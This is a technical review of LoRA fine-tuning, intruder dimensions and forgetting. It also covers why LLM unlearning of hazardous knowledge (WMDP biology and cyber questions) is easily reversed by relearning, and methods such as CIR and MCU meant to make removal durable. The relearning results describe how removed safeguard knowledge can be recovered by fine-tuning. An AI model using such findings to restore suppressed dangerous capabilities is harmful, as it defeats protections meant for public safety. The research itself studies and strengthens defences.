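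Besides low rank, the choice of scaling factor can add intruder dimensions and increase forgetting. LoRA multiplies BA by α/r, and a common choice is α = 2r. When α was fixed at 8 instead, even high-rank adapters concentrated their updates in relatively few directions. They had more intruder dimensions and forgot more than adapters with α = 2r, although they did about as well on the new task.

### Shrinking the intruders

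Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. A higher learning rate could increase both, so the correlation doesn't show that intruders cause forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore edited finished models. In each matrix, they multiplied the strength of the top intruder by a factor below 1, then measured accuracy on the new task and loss on pretraining text. The table shows percentage changes in accuracy and in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused.

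| Model and new task | LoRA rank | Forgetting, strength × 0.7 | Accuracy, strength × 0.7 | Forgetting, strength × 0.3 | Accuracy, strength × 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −33.2 | 0.0 | −50.6 | −1.6 |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | −11.0 | −0.6 | −14.5 | −8.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −28.2 | −2.7 | −46.5 | −15.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | −15.5 | +0.5 | −33.3 | −0.1 |
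| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −13.2 | −0.1 | −37.5 | −1.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 256 | −7.0 | −0.9 | −12.8 | −4.3 |

Moderate shrinking removed 7% to 33% of the forgetting and reduced accuracy only slightly. Stronger shrinking removed more, but in some low-rank adapters it also removed much of what the model had learned.

As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank an original singular vector of similar strength in the RoBERTa models. Forgetting rose sharply, and accuracy fell more than when they shrank the intruder. So shrinking just any strong direction doesn't reduce forgetting. But the control can't show that intruders do more harm than the rest of the update, because it removed part of the pretrained model instead of part of the update. Shrinking the whole update evenly would be a better comparison, since that alone accounted for Timber's gains on GSM8K in Altaf's test.

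### The strength at which a new direction takes the lead

A small example shows how a new direction can take the lead. Let W be a four-by-four matrix with 5, 3, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that it ignores the fourth input. Fine-tuning adds a rank-one piece of strength θ that connects the fourth input to the fourth output:

```
           [5  0  0  0]
W + ΔW  =  [0  3  0  0]
           [0  0  1  0]
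           [0  0  0  θ]
```

The singular values are now 5, 3, 1 and θ. The new direction ranks third when θ is 2 and second when θ is 4, and it becomes the leading direction once θ exceeds 5. Raising θ from 4.9 to 5.1 barely changes the matrix but replaces its leading direction with an orthogonal one. (Strictly, the fourth direction was already a singular vector of W with strength zero, so it passes the test for an intruder only if one leaves such vectors out of the comparison.)

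In a real matrix, a new direction usually overlaps slightly with all the old ones. W then adds to its strength, so it can stand out before θ reaches the largest singular value of W. For example, if W is a large square matrix of random numbers, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2, random matrix theory predicts that the new direction stands out once θ exceeds 1. Above that threshold, the leading singular value becomes θ + 1/θ, so a new direction of strength 2 produces a singular value of 2.5.

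Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, apply the same theory to the measured singular values of language models. Suppose the update is θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors with random directions relative to W. For a large matrix, a number λ above the largest singular value of W is then a singular value of W + ΔW when

D(λ) = 1/θ²

with

D(λ) = φ(λ) [cφ(λ) + (1 − c)/λ]

φ(λ) = (1/p) Σᵢ λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

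Here σᵢ are the singular values of W, p is the smaller of its two dimensions, and c is p divided by the larger dimension. When W is square, c = 1 and the condition reduces to φ(λ) = 1/θ. D falls as λ rises, so a stronger update produces a singular value further above the old ones.

The threshold strength is θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀), where z₀ is a point slightly above σ₁, the largest singular value of W. z₀ can't equal σ₁ because φ is infinite there. In a tiny matrix, θ̄ depends almost entirely on z₀. For the four-by-four example, the formula gives 0.37 when z₀ is 1% above σ₁ and 0.98 when it is 3% above. Real weight matrices have thousands of singular values, so the choice of z₀ matters less. In five base models, moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ changed the median layer's threshold by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4.

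The strongest direction of a LoRA update has strength γσ₁(BA), where γ is the scaling factor α/r. If one multiplies the whole adapter by s, its strongest direction reaches the threshold at the critical scale

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

The finished adapter has s = 1. A critical scale of 2 means the adapter would need to be twice as strong to create an intruder, and a critical scale below 1 means the formula predicts an intruder already. In every layer that Xie and Alanwar scanned, the gaps between the top singular values were too small for Wedin's bound to be informative, so it could not replace this formula.

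### Testing the formula

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models. They varied each adapter's strength over a hundredfold range and recorded the value at which the first intruder appeared in each weight matrix. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of the 9,840 layer scans. Intruders usually appeared somewhat earlier than predicted, partly because an adapter has several strong directions and any of them may cross the threshold first.

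The 82% is weak evidence for the formula, because assigning every layer the median measured threshold of its adapter puts 83% within a factor of two. However, that constant guess requires the measurements that the formula is meant to replace, and it gives no information about which layers will cross first. The formula predicts this order with a rank correlation of 0.66 between predicted and measured thresholds.

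But the simpler rule that θ must exceed σ₁, which Shuttleworth and colleagues used to explain intruders, ranks the layers slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72. The best evidence for the formula therefore comes from a second version, which excludes isolated large singular values of W before calculating the threshold and had an average correlation of 0.90. The two versions combined predicted 98% of thresholds to within a factor of two. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing these results, but it did equally well on six adapters trained by others.

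They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Two adapters show how different the effect of scaling can be:

| Adapter | Median measured threshold | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 1.74 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

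Across 16 adapters, the scale at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median threshold. Some correlation would arise even if intruders were harmless, because the adapters differ in strength and doubling an adapter's strength halves both numbers.

### Equal-norm tests and the 62% cut in forgetting

Xie and Alanwar compared changes of equal total norm to separate the effect of the threshold from that of size. They strengthened the adapter either only in layers predicted to be above their thresholds or only in layers predicted to be below. In Mistral-7B, strengthening it in the layers above raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while strengthening it in the layers below raised perplexity only to 39. In the other two models, the layers above did only about 1.5 times as much damage as the layers below.

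This is better evidence than the correlation, but the two sets of layers may differ in other ways. A low threshold generally means W has small singular values, so an update of the same norm is a larger change relative to W. Scaling each layer's update in proportion to the norm of W would help rule out relative size as the explanation.

A second experiment applied artificial updates, all with the same norm relative to the threshold, to about 24 matrices of Qwen2.5-7B. Rank-one updates in random directions created intruders in every matrix once the updates reached half their full strength, as predicted. When the update was spread over 16 random directions, intruders appeared only at three times that strength. Updates along the leading directions of W created none at any strength. These results support the theory of how intruders form, but they don't show whether the updates without intruders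 were harmless.

Xie and Alanwar then used the threshold to limit forgetting. They estimated from an earlier run how strong the strongest direction in each layer would become, then lowered that layer's α before training so that the direction would end at about 70% of its threshold. They tested this on a rank-256 adapter for Mistral-7B, which ordinarily had intruders in 91% of its layers. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 1.77 instead of 4.71, which reduced forgetting by 62% without hurting performance on the new task.

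Most of the benefit came from making the update smaller. Lowering α uniformly by the same average amount worked about as well as setting it layer by layer. Halving the learning rate worked better, cutting the rise in perplexity by 76%, to 1.12, with similar results on mathematics. The formula is still useful for identifying models that need a weaker update. It correctly placed Qwen2.5-7B well below its thresholds, and the method made almost no difference on that model.

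### LoRA and full fine-tuning

When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data, the strongest new direction was 100 to 200 times too weak to create an intruder. They attribute this to full fine-tuning spreading its energy over many directions, about 385 in Qwen and 345 in Llama by participation ratio. That can explain only part of the gap, because spreading a fixed amount of energy over 385 directions instead of one weakens the strongest by at most a factor of √385, or about 20. The full updates were probably also smaller, or much of their strength lay along the leading directions of W, which this measurement excludes.

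Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, though it also learns less. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA forgot less when the two methods reached equal accuracy on RoBERTa's tasks. LoRA should forget more if intruders were the main cause of forgetting, so full fine-tuning must cause forgetting in some other way. LoRA's advantage depended on the learning rate, and with high rates and many intruders it forgot more than full fine-tuning.

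Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that LoRA appears to forget less than full fine-tuning because studies compare each method at a single learning rate. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many rates and evaluated several checkpoints from each run. When full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining, they found, for every LoRA checkpoint, a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. When they compared the methods only at the rate that gave each its best score on the new task, LoRA again seemed to forget less, as in the earlier study.

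Other results suggest that the learning rate affects forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models of 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish, always to the same loss. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning caused less forgetting of English, with diminishing returns. Few comparisons of adapter methods control for the learning rate. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reviewed 64 papers that introduced such methods. Only seven clearly showed that they had chosen the learning rate from at least three candidates per method, using separate validation data.

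Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for six adapter methods and repeated each run with three seeds. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently while remaining competitive on the new task. PiSSA, which starts its adapter in the leading directions of W, often forgot more. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning, so it doesn't conflict with the results of *Optimizer-Model Consistency*.

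Studies conflict on whether LoRA causes more forgetting than full fine-tuning when a model is trained on several tasks in sequence. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruders, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, where accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA.

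The BERT models trained with LoRA also learned less, which may explain part of the conflict. Their final accuracy averaged 59.5%, against 64.5% for full fine-tuning, even though they had forgotten almost nothing. They must therefore have been less accurate just after learning the tasks, which left less accuracy to lose. In the RoBERTa experiment, both methods started from equal accuracy on the first task.

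How thoroughly a model has learned the first task may also affect whether LoRA reduces forgetting. In a mathematical model of a small network, *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning only if the second task begins before the network's units have specialised in the first. If it begins later, LoRA reuses the specialised units and forgets just as much.

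### Damage without intruders

The leading directions of the original W also seem to matter for forgetting, whether or not an update creates intruders. Li and colleagues took models fine-tuned with each of their six methods and restored the dominant, intermediate or weakest singular components of W. For every method, restoring the dominant components undid the most forgetting on average, even when it changed the weights less than restoring the others did. This supports premise 4 for the leading directions of W, but the test, like the earlier ones, doesn't control for the change in the layer's output.

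A direction with a small singular value can still carry a lot of a layer's output, as in the two-by-two example. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Context-oriented Decomposition for Task-aware Low-rank Adaptation*, removed up to 1,024 of the weakest components from each weight matrix W of LLaMA-2-7B. Perplexity rose only slightly when they chose the components after weighting W by the covariance of its input activations, but rose more when they chose them by the singular values of W alone.

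An update can also ruin a model without being strong in any one direction. Altaf showed this with random updates that destroyed most of a model's mathematical ability. If an update's input directions are random, the expected squared change in a layer's output depends only on the update's total energy, not on how many directions it is spread across. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the strongest direction of a random update is only about 1/32 as strong as a rank-one update with the same energy. The random update can therefore stay well below the intruder threshold while disturbing the output just as much on average.

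Full fine-tuning can therefore cause forgetting even when it spreads its change over many directions. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is an imperfect measure of this damage. In Altaf's test, it rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with the random update and to 50.1 with the real post-training update of the same size, because a model trained as an assistant predicts ordinary web text less well. The perplexity increases that Xie and Alanwar count as forgetting may therefore reflect changes in style as well as lost ability.

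## Why unlearning in dominant directions is easily reversed

Unlearning deliberately causes the forgetting that fine-tuning causes as a side effect, but a short run of further training often restores the removed knowledge. Xiao et al. and Sondej et al. attribute this to the dominant directions, meaning the high-variance directions of a layer's activations on the forget set, not the leading singular vectors of W. They argue that unlearning and relearning mostly change the same few directions. This would support premise 5, that later training readily overwrites edits made in those directions.

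### The relearning test

A model that stops answering a question may still have the answer in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They count the answer as removed only if the weights no longer depend on which year is correct.

Nobody can try every way of extracting an answer from a model's weights, so Deeb and Roger use the relearning test. After unlearning, they fine-tune the model on most of the facts it was meant to forget, then question it about the rest. The facts must be independent of one another, like the founding year of the WHO and the year of an unrelated event.

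The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after this fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the rate was above 88% for all three unlearning methods. This slightly overstates the recovery, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model regained about 81% of the accuracy above chance. Fine-tuning restored most of the forgotten dates even when stronger unlearning had cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

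Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of harmless facts, the years of twentieth-century events. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the model gave to the right answer. The original model's average was 68.4.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning | Share of above-chance score present after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46.1 | 64.0 | 90% |
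| NPO | 27.9 | 63.4 | 88% |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 91% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 61% |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the model to disfavour the text it should forget. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations on that text towards a random vector, and MLP Breaking makes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks orthogonal to their original outputs.

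Deeb and Roger found one exception to the high recovery rates. When they taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% accuracy after the same relearning, so little of this knowledge seems to have survived unlearning. Benchmarks that insert facts by fine-tuning before removing them may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is.

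The test can show that knowledge survived unlearning, but it can't rule out that possibility. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Relearning raised accuracy from 35% to 83%. But if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, relearning some facts might not reveal the others.

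### Change and recovery along each component

Xiao and colleagues measured where these changes occur. Let hₒ, hᵤ and hᵣ be a token's activation vector in the original, unlearned and relearned models, and let vₖ be the kth principal component of the original activations on the forget set. They define

change ratioₖ = |(hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ| / Σⱼ |(hᵤ − hₒ)·vⱼ|

recovery ratioₖ = (hᵤ − hᵣ)·vₖ / (hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ

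Suppose an activation has a value of 10 along one component and 1 along another. Unlearning changes these values to 4 and 0.5, and relearning then changes them to 9.4 and 0.6. The change ratios, or each component's share of the total change from unlearning, are 92% and 8%. The recovery ratios, or the fraction of each component's change that relearning reverses, are 90% and 20%.

They report three observations on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over its layers:

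1. The first few components hold most of the variance.
2. Gradient ascent changes these components far more than the minor ones.
3. Relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change in the dominant components, and much less of the change in the minor ones.

The second and third patterns also appeared with the other unlearning methods in the table and when LoRA replaced full fine-tuning.

The second observation is weaker than it seems because activations are already larger along dominant components. In the example, unlearning removed similar proportions of the first and second values (60% and 50%), yet the change ratios are 92% and 8%. Shrinking every activation by the same percentage would also produce high change ratios in the dominant components. Dividing each change by the component's usual spread would be a fairer measure. The recovery ratio avoids this problem because it compares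 each component's recovery with its own earlier change, though it becomes noisy when that change is tiny.

### The two theorems

Xiao and colleagues derive both patterns from the variances. Let σₖ² be the variance along component k. Their first theorem states that the mean squared change from unlearning is proportional to σₖ², apart from a small noise term. The second states that after T steps of relearning,

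recovery ratioₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where c is a positive constant. This is the same exponential law that governs the least-squares layer, with the original weights as the target.

An appendix gives a version for the weights that is easier to interpret. It treats ΔW as a sum of pieces, each connecting one input direction to one output direction. Relearning shrinks each piece at a rate proportional to αβ, where α is the variance of the relearning activations along the input direction and β is the mean squared output gradient along the output direction. High input variance therefore speeds up recovery only if the loss is also sensitive to the output direction.

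In the earlier example, the input variances were 100, 10 and 1. If unlearning moves the weights equally far along all three directions, the law implies that relearning for t = 0.05 undoes 99%, 39% and 5% of the three changes, respectively. About 42% of the update's energy remains, but only 4% of its mean squared effect on the layer's outputs, because the remaining changes are mostly in directions where the inputs vary least. If unlearning had moved the weights only along the lowest-variance direction, 90% of its mean squared effect would have remained, but it would have had to move them about six times as far to have the same initial effect.

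### Testing the premises

The theorems assume that the model responds linearly to small changes in its weights. Xiao and colleagues ran relearning for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on the historical dates and 100 on their other datasets, so the changes may not have stayed small. Differences in recovery speed also can't explain why minor components resist long relearning, because the law predicts at least 99% recovery in all three directions of the example by t = 5.

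Xiao and colleagues also suggest that minor components encode details of individual examples, so the gradients from different facts disagree there and cancel out. Relearning one set of dates would then do little to restore another, however long the relearning lasted. This is plausible for independent facts, but it depends on how much the facts share along a component, not on the component's variance. Measuring how closely gradients from different facts agree in each component would test this explanation.

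The proof of the second theorem also has a gap, because it treats the amount the error signals vary along each component as the speed at which the average error shrinks. The two match approximately when a model's predicted probabilities fit the data well, but a freshly unlearned model fits the forget set badly by design. The proof also concerns the activations entering a feed-forward matrix, while the main measurements use the outputs of the down projections. The theorems are better read as an explanation of the general pattern than as a prediction of particular recovery ratios.

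Another premise is that the relearning data share the forget set's main directions. The relearning test nearly guarantees this by drawing the training facts and the held-out facts from one list. Training on other data is a harder test, but it can also restore what a model has unlearned. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small image classifiers made to unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Accuracy on these pictures fell to around 50%, then returned to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. A classifier trained from scratch without the pictures stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the retain set alone does not explain the recovery. Recovery was somewhat weaker when new images replaced the retain set, which suggests that it also matters whether the model has trained on the fine-tuning data before.

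Language models show a similar effect. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used questions about invented authors and measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs less of an answer as a prompt to complete the rest. After unlearning with RMU, Llama-3.2-1B had an extraction strength of 0.105. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to 0.412, and adding the forget set raised it to 0.742. A model that had never learned the facts stayed at about 0.06 to 0.07 after the same fine-tuning. Retain data can restore part of what was lost, and data closer to the forget set restore more.

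Sondej and colleagues compared fine-tuning on related and unrelated text after unlearning, but the effects were too small to be conclusive. NPO had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average probability for the removed answers only from 16.0% to 13.7%. Fine-tuning on similar facts raised it to 14.8% and on general biology text to 14.2%, while unrelated Wikipedia text had no effect. More closely related text restored more, which fits the premise. But the same fine-tuning also raised the original model's probability, by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 points respectively, so much of the apparent recovery may be ordinary learning.

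### The overlap between unlearning and relearning updates

To test the idea on the weights, Sondej and colleagues took the principal components of the activations entering the feed-forward matrices in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, again on a forget set, and measured how much of each weight update ΔW acts on them. For four existing unlearning methods, the top 50 components held 33–41% of the update's energy within the components analysed. For a relearning update, produced by 50 steps of fine-tuning on the forget set, they held 34%.

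These shares depend on how many components the analysis covered. An appendix gives the number as 400 for two other models, and the variance figures for Llama-3.1-8B also stop at 400. If the main result uses the same number, an even spread would put 12.5% of the energy in the top 50. The unlearning and relearning updates would then have about three times that share in the top 50, with roughly two thirds of the analysed energy in the other 350. The shares also leave out any energy beyond the analysed components, so they don't show what fraction of the whole update is in the top 50.

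The concentration in dominant directions varies with depth. One unlearning method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In Qwen3-8B, this method put 28% of the analysed energy in the top 50 singular directions in the first layer and 84% in the last.

The unlearning and relearning updates would overlap to some extent even if relearning reversed nothing, because both come from training on similar text. Their signed cosine would be a more direct test of reversal, since it should be clearly negative if relearning undoes unlearning.

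### Whether the top directions are really shared

The retain set varies strongly along the top components, and the forget set varies along them even more. Sondej and colleagues object to editing these components because of the retain set's variation. The table gives each group's share of the total variance in the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the retain set is ordinary biology text. The last row follows by subtraction.

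| Components, strongest first | Forget set | Retain set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| All others | 35.1% | 72.2% | 0.5 |

By the ratio, the top components are the most specific to the forget set, and the weakest are more typical of the retain set. This is partly because the analysis ranks components by their variance on the forget set. The pattern also depends on the layer. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the top ten components accounted for 18.6% of the forget set's variance and 18.5% of the retain set's, so they were not specific to either set.

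(The paper also states that the top 50 components hold 36.4% of the retain set's variance, which conflicts with the 14.4% that the table gives for the top 100. The figure would fit if it were a share of the variance within the 400 components, but the same explanation doesn't work for the figure given for Qwen3.5-9B.)

The argument for avoiding the top components is therefore that the retain set varies a lot along them in absolute terms. Whether that is reason enough to avoid them depends on whether the edit is meant to be lasting or precise.

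How long an edit lasts depends on the absolute variance of the relearning data along the edited direction, because under the rate law that variance determines the speed of relearning. Its ratio to the variance of other data doesn't matter. Each of the top ten components has about 38 times as much forget-set variance as a component ranked between 300 and 400, and about 13 times as much retain-set variance. Training on either kind of text should therefore undo an edit in the top components sooner than one in the lower-ranked components.

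As with rank-one edits, a direction that matters more to the target needs a smaller change, so absolute variance alone is not enough to determine where an edit would be precise. For a given mean squared change in the outputs on the forget set, the damage to the retain set is proportional to the retain variance divided by the forget variance. This ratio is 0.23 for the top ten components and 0.72 for components 300 to 400, so by this measure the top components are the better place to edit.

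However, an update can change the outputs on the forget set without removing particular facts. A component that represents viruses in general may vary a lot on the forget set without distinguishing one fact about viruses from another, so the variance doesn't show where the distinguishing information is. Sondej and colleagues also derive the update that removes the most for a given effect on the retain set. They divide the forget-set gradient by the retain set's variance along each input direction and apply a similar correction on the output side. This weakens changes along the top components but does not prevent them.

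Sondej and colleagues ran an experiment that supports their view more than the variance figures do. They ranked directions by strength in the forget-set gradient, grouped them into bands, and confined unlearning to one band at a time. Updates in the weaker bands generally removed more knowledge, and relearning restored less of it. The exception was a test that tried to remove a harmful tendency from Qwen3.5-9B, where updates in the stronger bands seemed to remove more at first but were less robust to relearning. Avoiding the top directions can therefore improve precision as well as durability, even though the ratio of variances implies that it should reduce precision.

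### Distance from the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues propose instead that unlearned models recover because their weights stay too close to the original model's. They measure closeness by the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. In their image classifiers, methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. One of the most resistant methods adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. The most resistant models were also the least accurate on new images.

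They also blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in varying proportions. For methods that relearning easily reversed, the blends stayed accurate in every proportion. Accuracy collapsed partway when they blended the original with a model retrained from scratch. Distance predicted how easily relearning would reverse a method more reliably than the accuracy of the blends did.

Some evidence from language models supports this account. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's internal representations of toxic and harmless text more alike. The method moved the weights much further than DPO or NPO did, and it resisted relearning better. But the methods also differ in what they train the model to do, so the larger weight change may not explain the better resistance.

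Chen and colleagues found that the distance the weights moved only weakly predicted robustness across 30 unlearned language models, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and recovery. Their own measure, based on whether an update falls on weights whose inputs are more active on the forget set than on the retain set, had a correlation of −0.78 with recovery. When they excluded models made with their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for their measure. In Llama-3.2-1B, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far (0.75 and 0.77), but extraction strength rose by an average of 0.12 after NPO and 0.42 after RMU.

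A model can also move far from the original while unlearning almost nothing. Chen and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B, moving it almost as far as their pruning method did. Accuracy on the questions it was supposed to forget fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning on the retain set then did not raise accuracy, so the model looked robust even though there was almost nothing to recover.

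Chen and colleagues propose a measure that favours a high ratio of forget-set to retain-set activity, but this ratio is highest in the components that Sondej and colleagues want to avoid. Both results can hold, because Chen and colleagues compare individual inputs to a matrix rather than principal components. Their measure also mainly separates pruning from ordinary training, and it distinguishes poorly between methods that change all the weights a little.

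The size of a weight change could still affect how easily it is reversed, depending on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, the rate law predicts that relearning undoes the same fraction of a change whatever its size. But Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Chen and colleagues relearned with a variant of Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001, so even 1,000 steps could move a weight by only about 0.01. If pruning had changed a weight from 0.02 to zero, those steps could not fully restore it. Pruned models may therefore have resisted relearning partly because the run was short and its steps were small.

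Direction could also explain why distance predicts robustness. Edits in low-variance directions have to move the weights further to have the same effect (about six times as far in the three-direction example), so more durable edits would tend to be longer even if length had no effect on durability. The experiment with separate bands doesn't settle this because it didn't hold update length fixed. Comparing updates of equal length in different directions, and relearning with both Adam and plain gradient descent, would show how much each factor contributes.

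## Writing edits into low-variance directions

If relearning quickly undoes changes in high-variance directions, an unlearning method could try to make its changes in low-variance directions instead. Three recent methods do this at different points in the calculation. CIR (2025) filters the activations and output gradients before combining them into a weight update. MCU (May 2026) modifies the loss so that changes in the strongest directions no longer reduce it. RepSelect (June 2026) filters the gradient after computing it.

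The three methods also define strong directions differently, and none uses the singular vectors of W. CIR uses the principal components of a layer's input activations and of its output gradients, while MCU uses the principal components of the layer's outputs. RepSelect uses the leading singular vectors of the gradient summed over the forget set, which are the leading directions of a single gradient ascent update.

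### CIR

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* starts from the assumption that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant to the fact being removed. For each feed-forward matrix that it trains, CIR works as follows:

1. Run the model on the forget set and record each token's input activation x and output gradient g.
2. Compute the mean and the top principal components of both sets of vectors, 24 for the activations and 36 for the gradients.
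3. Subtract from every x and g the part along the mean, then the parts along those components.
4. Add up the products gxᵀ of the filtered vectors to get the update, and rescale it to a fixed norm.
5. Recompute the components after each pass through the data.

Suppose x = 10c + s and g = 4d + 2e, where c and d are common directions and s and e are specific to the fact. The ordinary update gxᵀ is the sum of 40dcᵀ, 20ecᵀ, 4dsᵀ and 2esᵀ. CIR keeps only 2esᵀ, which has 0.2% of the energy, and step 4 rescales it to make up for the lost size.

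Sondej and Yang tested CIR on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. In one comparison on the cyber questions, they used the same loss and the same layers of Llama-3.1-8B with and without CIR, and let the model's loss on Wikipedia text rise by at most 0.5%. Accuracy after relearning was 57.2% without CIR and 43.7% with it, compared with 25% for guessing. Switching to the MLP Breaking loss lowered accuracy further, to 37.4%.

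The headline results are less informative. Sondej and Yang report that CIR lowered post-relearning accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cyber, while an earlier abstract of theirs gives 30 and 6 times. The baselines had barely any lasting effect, so small changes in their results change these ratios a lot.

Sondej and Yang also found a link between side effects and reversibility. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded the accuracy when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Relearning usually reversed only the unlearning done after that point. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold for which this held, so the figure may not apply to other models or methods.

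### MCU

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), by Xiao and colleagues, modifies losses that act on a model's internal vectors, such as RMU and MLP Breaking. It runs the original model on the forget set and finds the mean and the top K − 1 principal components of a layer's outputs. For MLP Breaking, it then removes these K directions from both the original and the current outputs and applies the loss to what remains.

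Suppose a layer originally outputs (10, 1) and the first entry is the dominant component. Ordinary MLP Breaking pushes the output towards being orthogonal to (10, 1), and the quickest way to do that is to shrink the first entry. MCU compares only the second entries, so changing the first no longer lowers the loss. The weight update may still involve dominant directions, because MCU doesn't filter the layer's inputs. CIR does filter them, so the two methods can be used together.

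The table shows accuracy on the WMDP cyber questions, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 57.6. Relearning used 80% of the facts, and the scores are for the other 20%.

| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 25.1 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 22.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 11.6 |
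| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 28.4 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 26.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 17.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 5.7 |

MCU does little without CIR. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowers accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%, while adding it to MLP Breaking with CIR lowers accuracy from 37.2% to 31.6%. Adding CIR alone to MLP Breaking has a much larger effect, lowering accuracy from 55.8% to 37.2%. It also makes MLP Breaking far less disruptive, reducing the increase in loss on Wikipedia text from 13% to 0.1%.

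The recovery gap exaggerates the benefit of MCU. In the last two rows, the gap shrinks by 11.3 points, but half of that reduction comes from higher accuracy before relearning. Without MCU, accuracy before relearning is 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could gain almost five points without recovering any knowledge.

To remove this problem, Xiao and colleagues compared checkpoints that had nearly equal accuracy before relearning. After relearning, accuracy on cyber was 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it, and accuracy on biology was 29.6% without MCU and 25.4% with it. So MCU did help in these runs, though by less than the gaps suggest. The MCU checkpoints had trained for 2.2 times as many steps on cyber and 1.5 times as many on biology, so their weights may also have moved further.

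A control experiment tested whether it matters which directions MCU removes. Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of components from the middle of the ranking, or the same number of random directions:

| Directions removed from the loss | Cyber, after relearning | Biology, after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 29.7 |
| Random | 37.6 | 29.7 |
| Middle components | 36.9 | 29.3 |
| Mean and top components | 31.6 | 26.4 |

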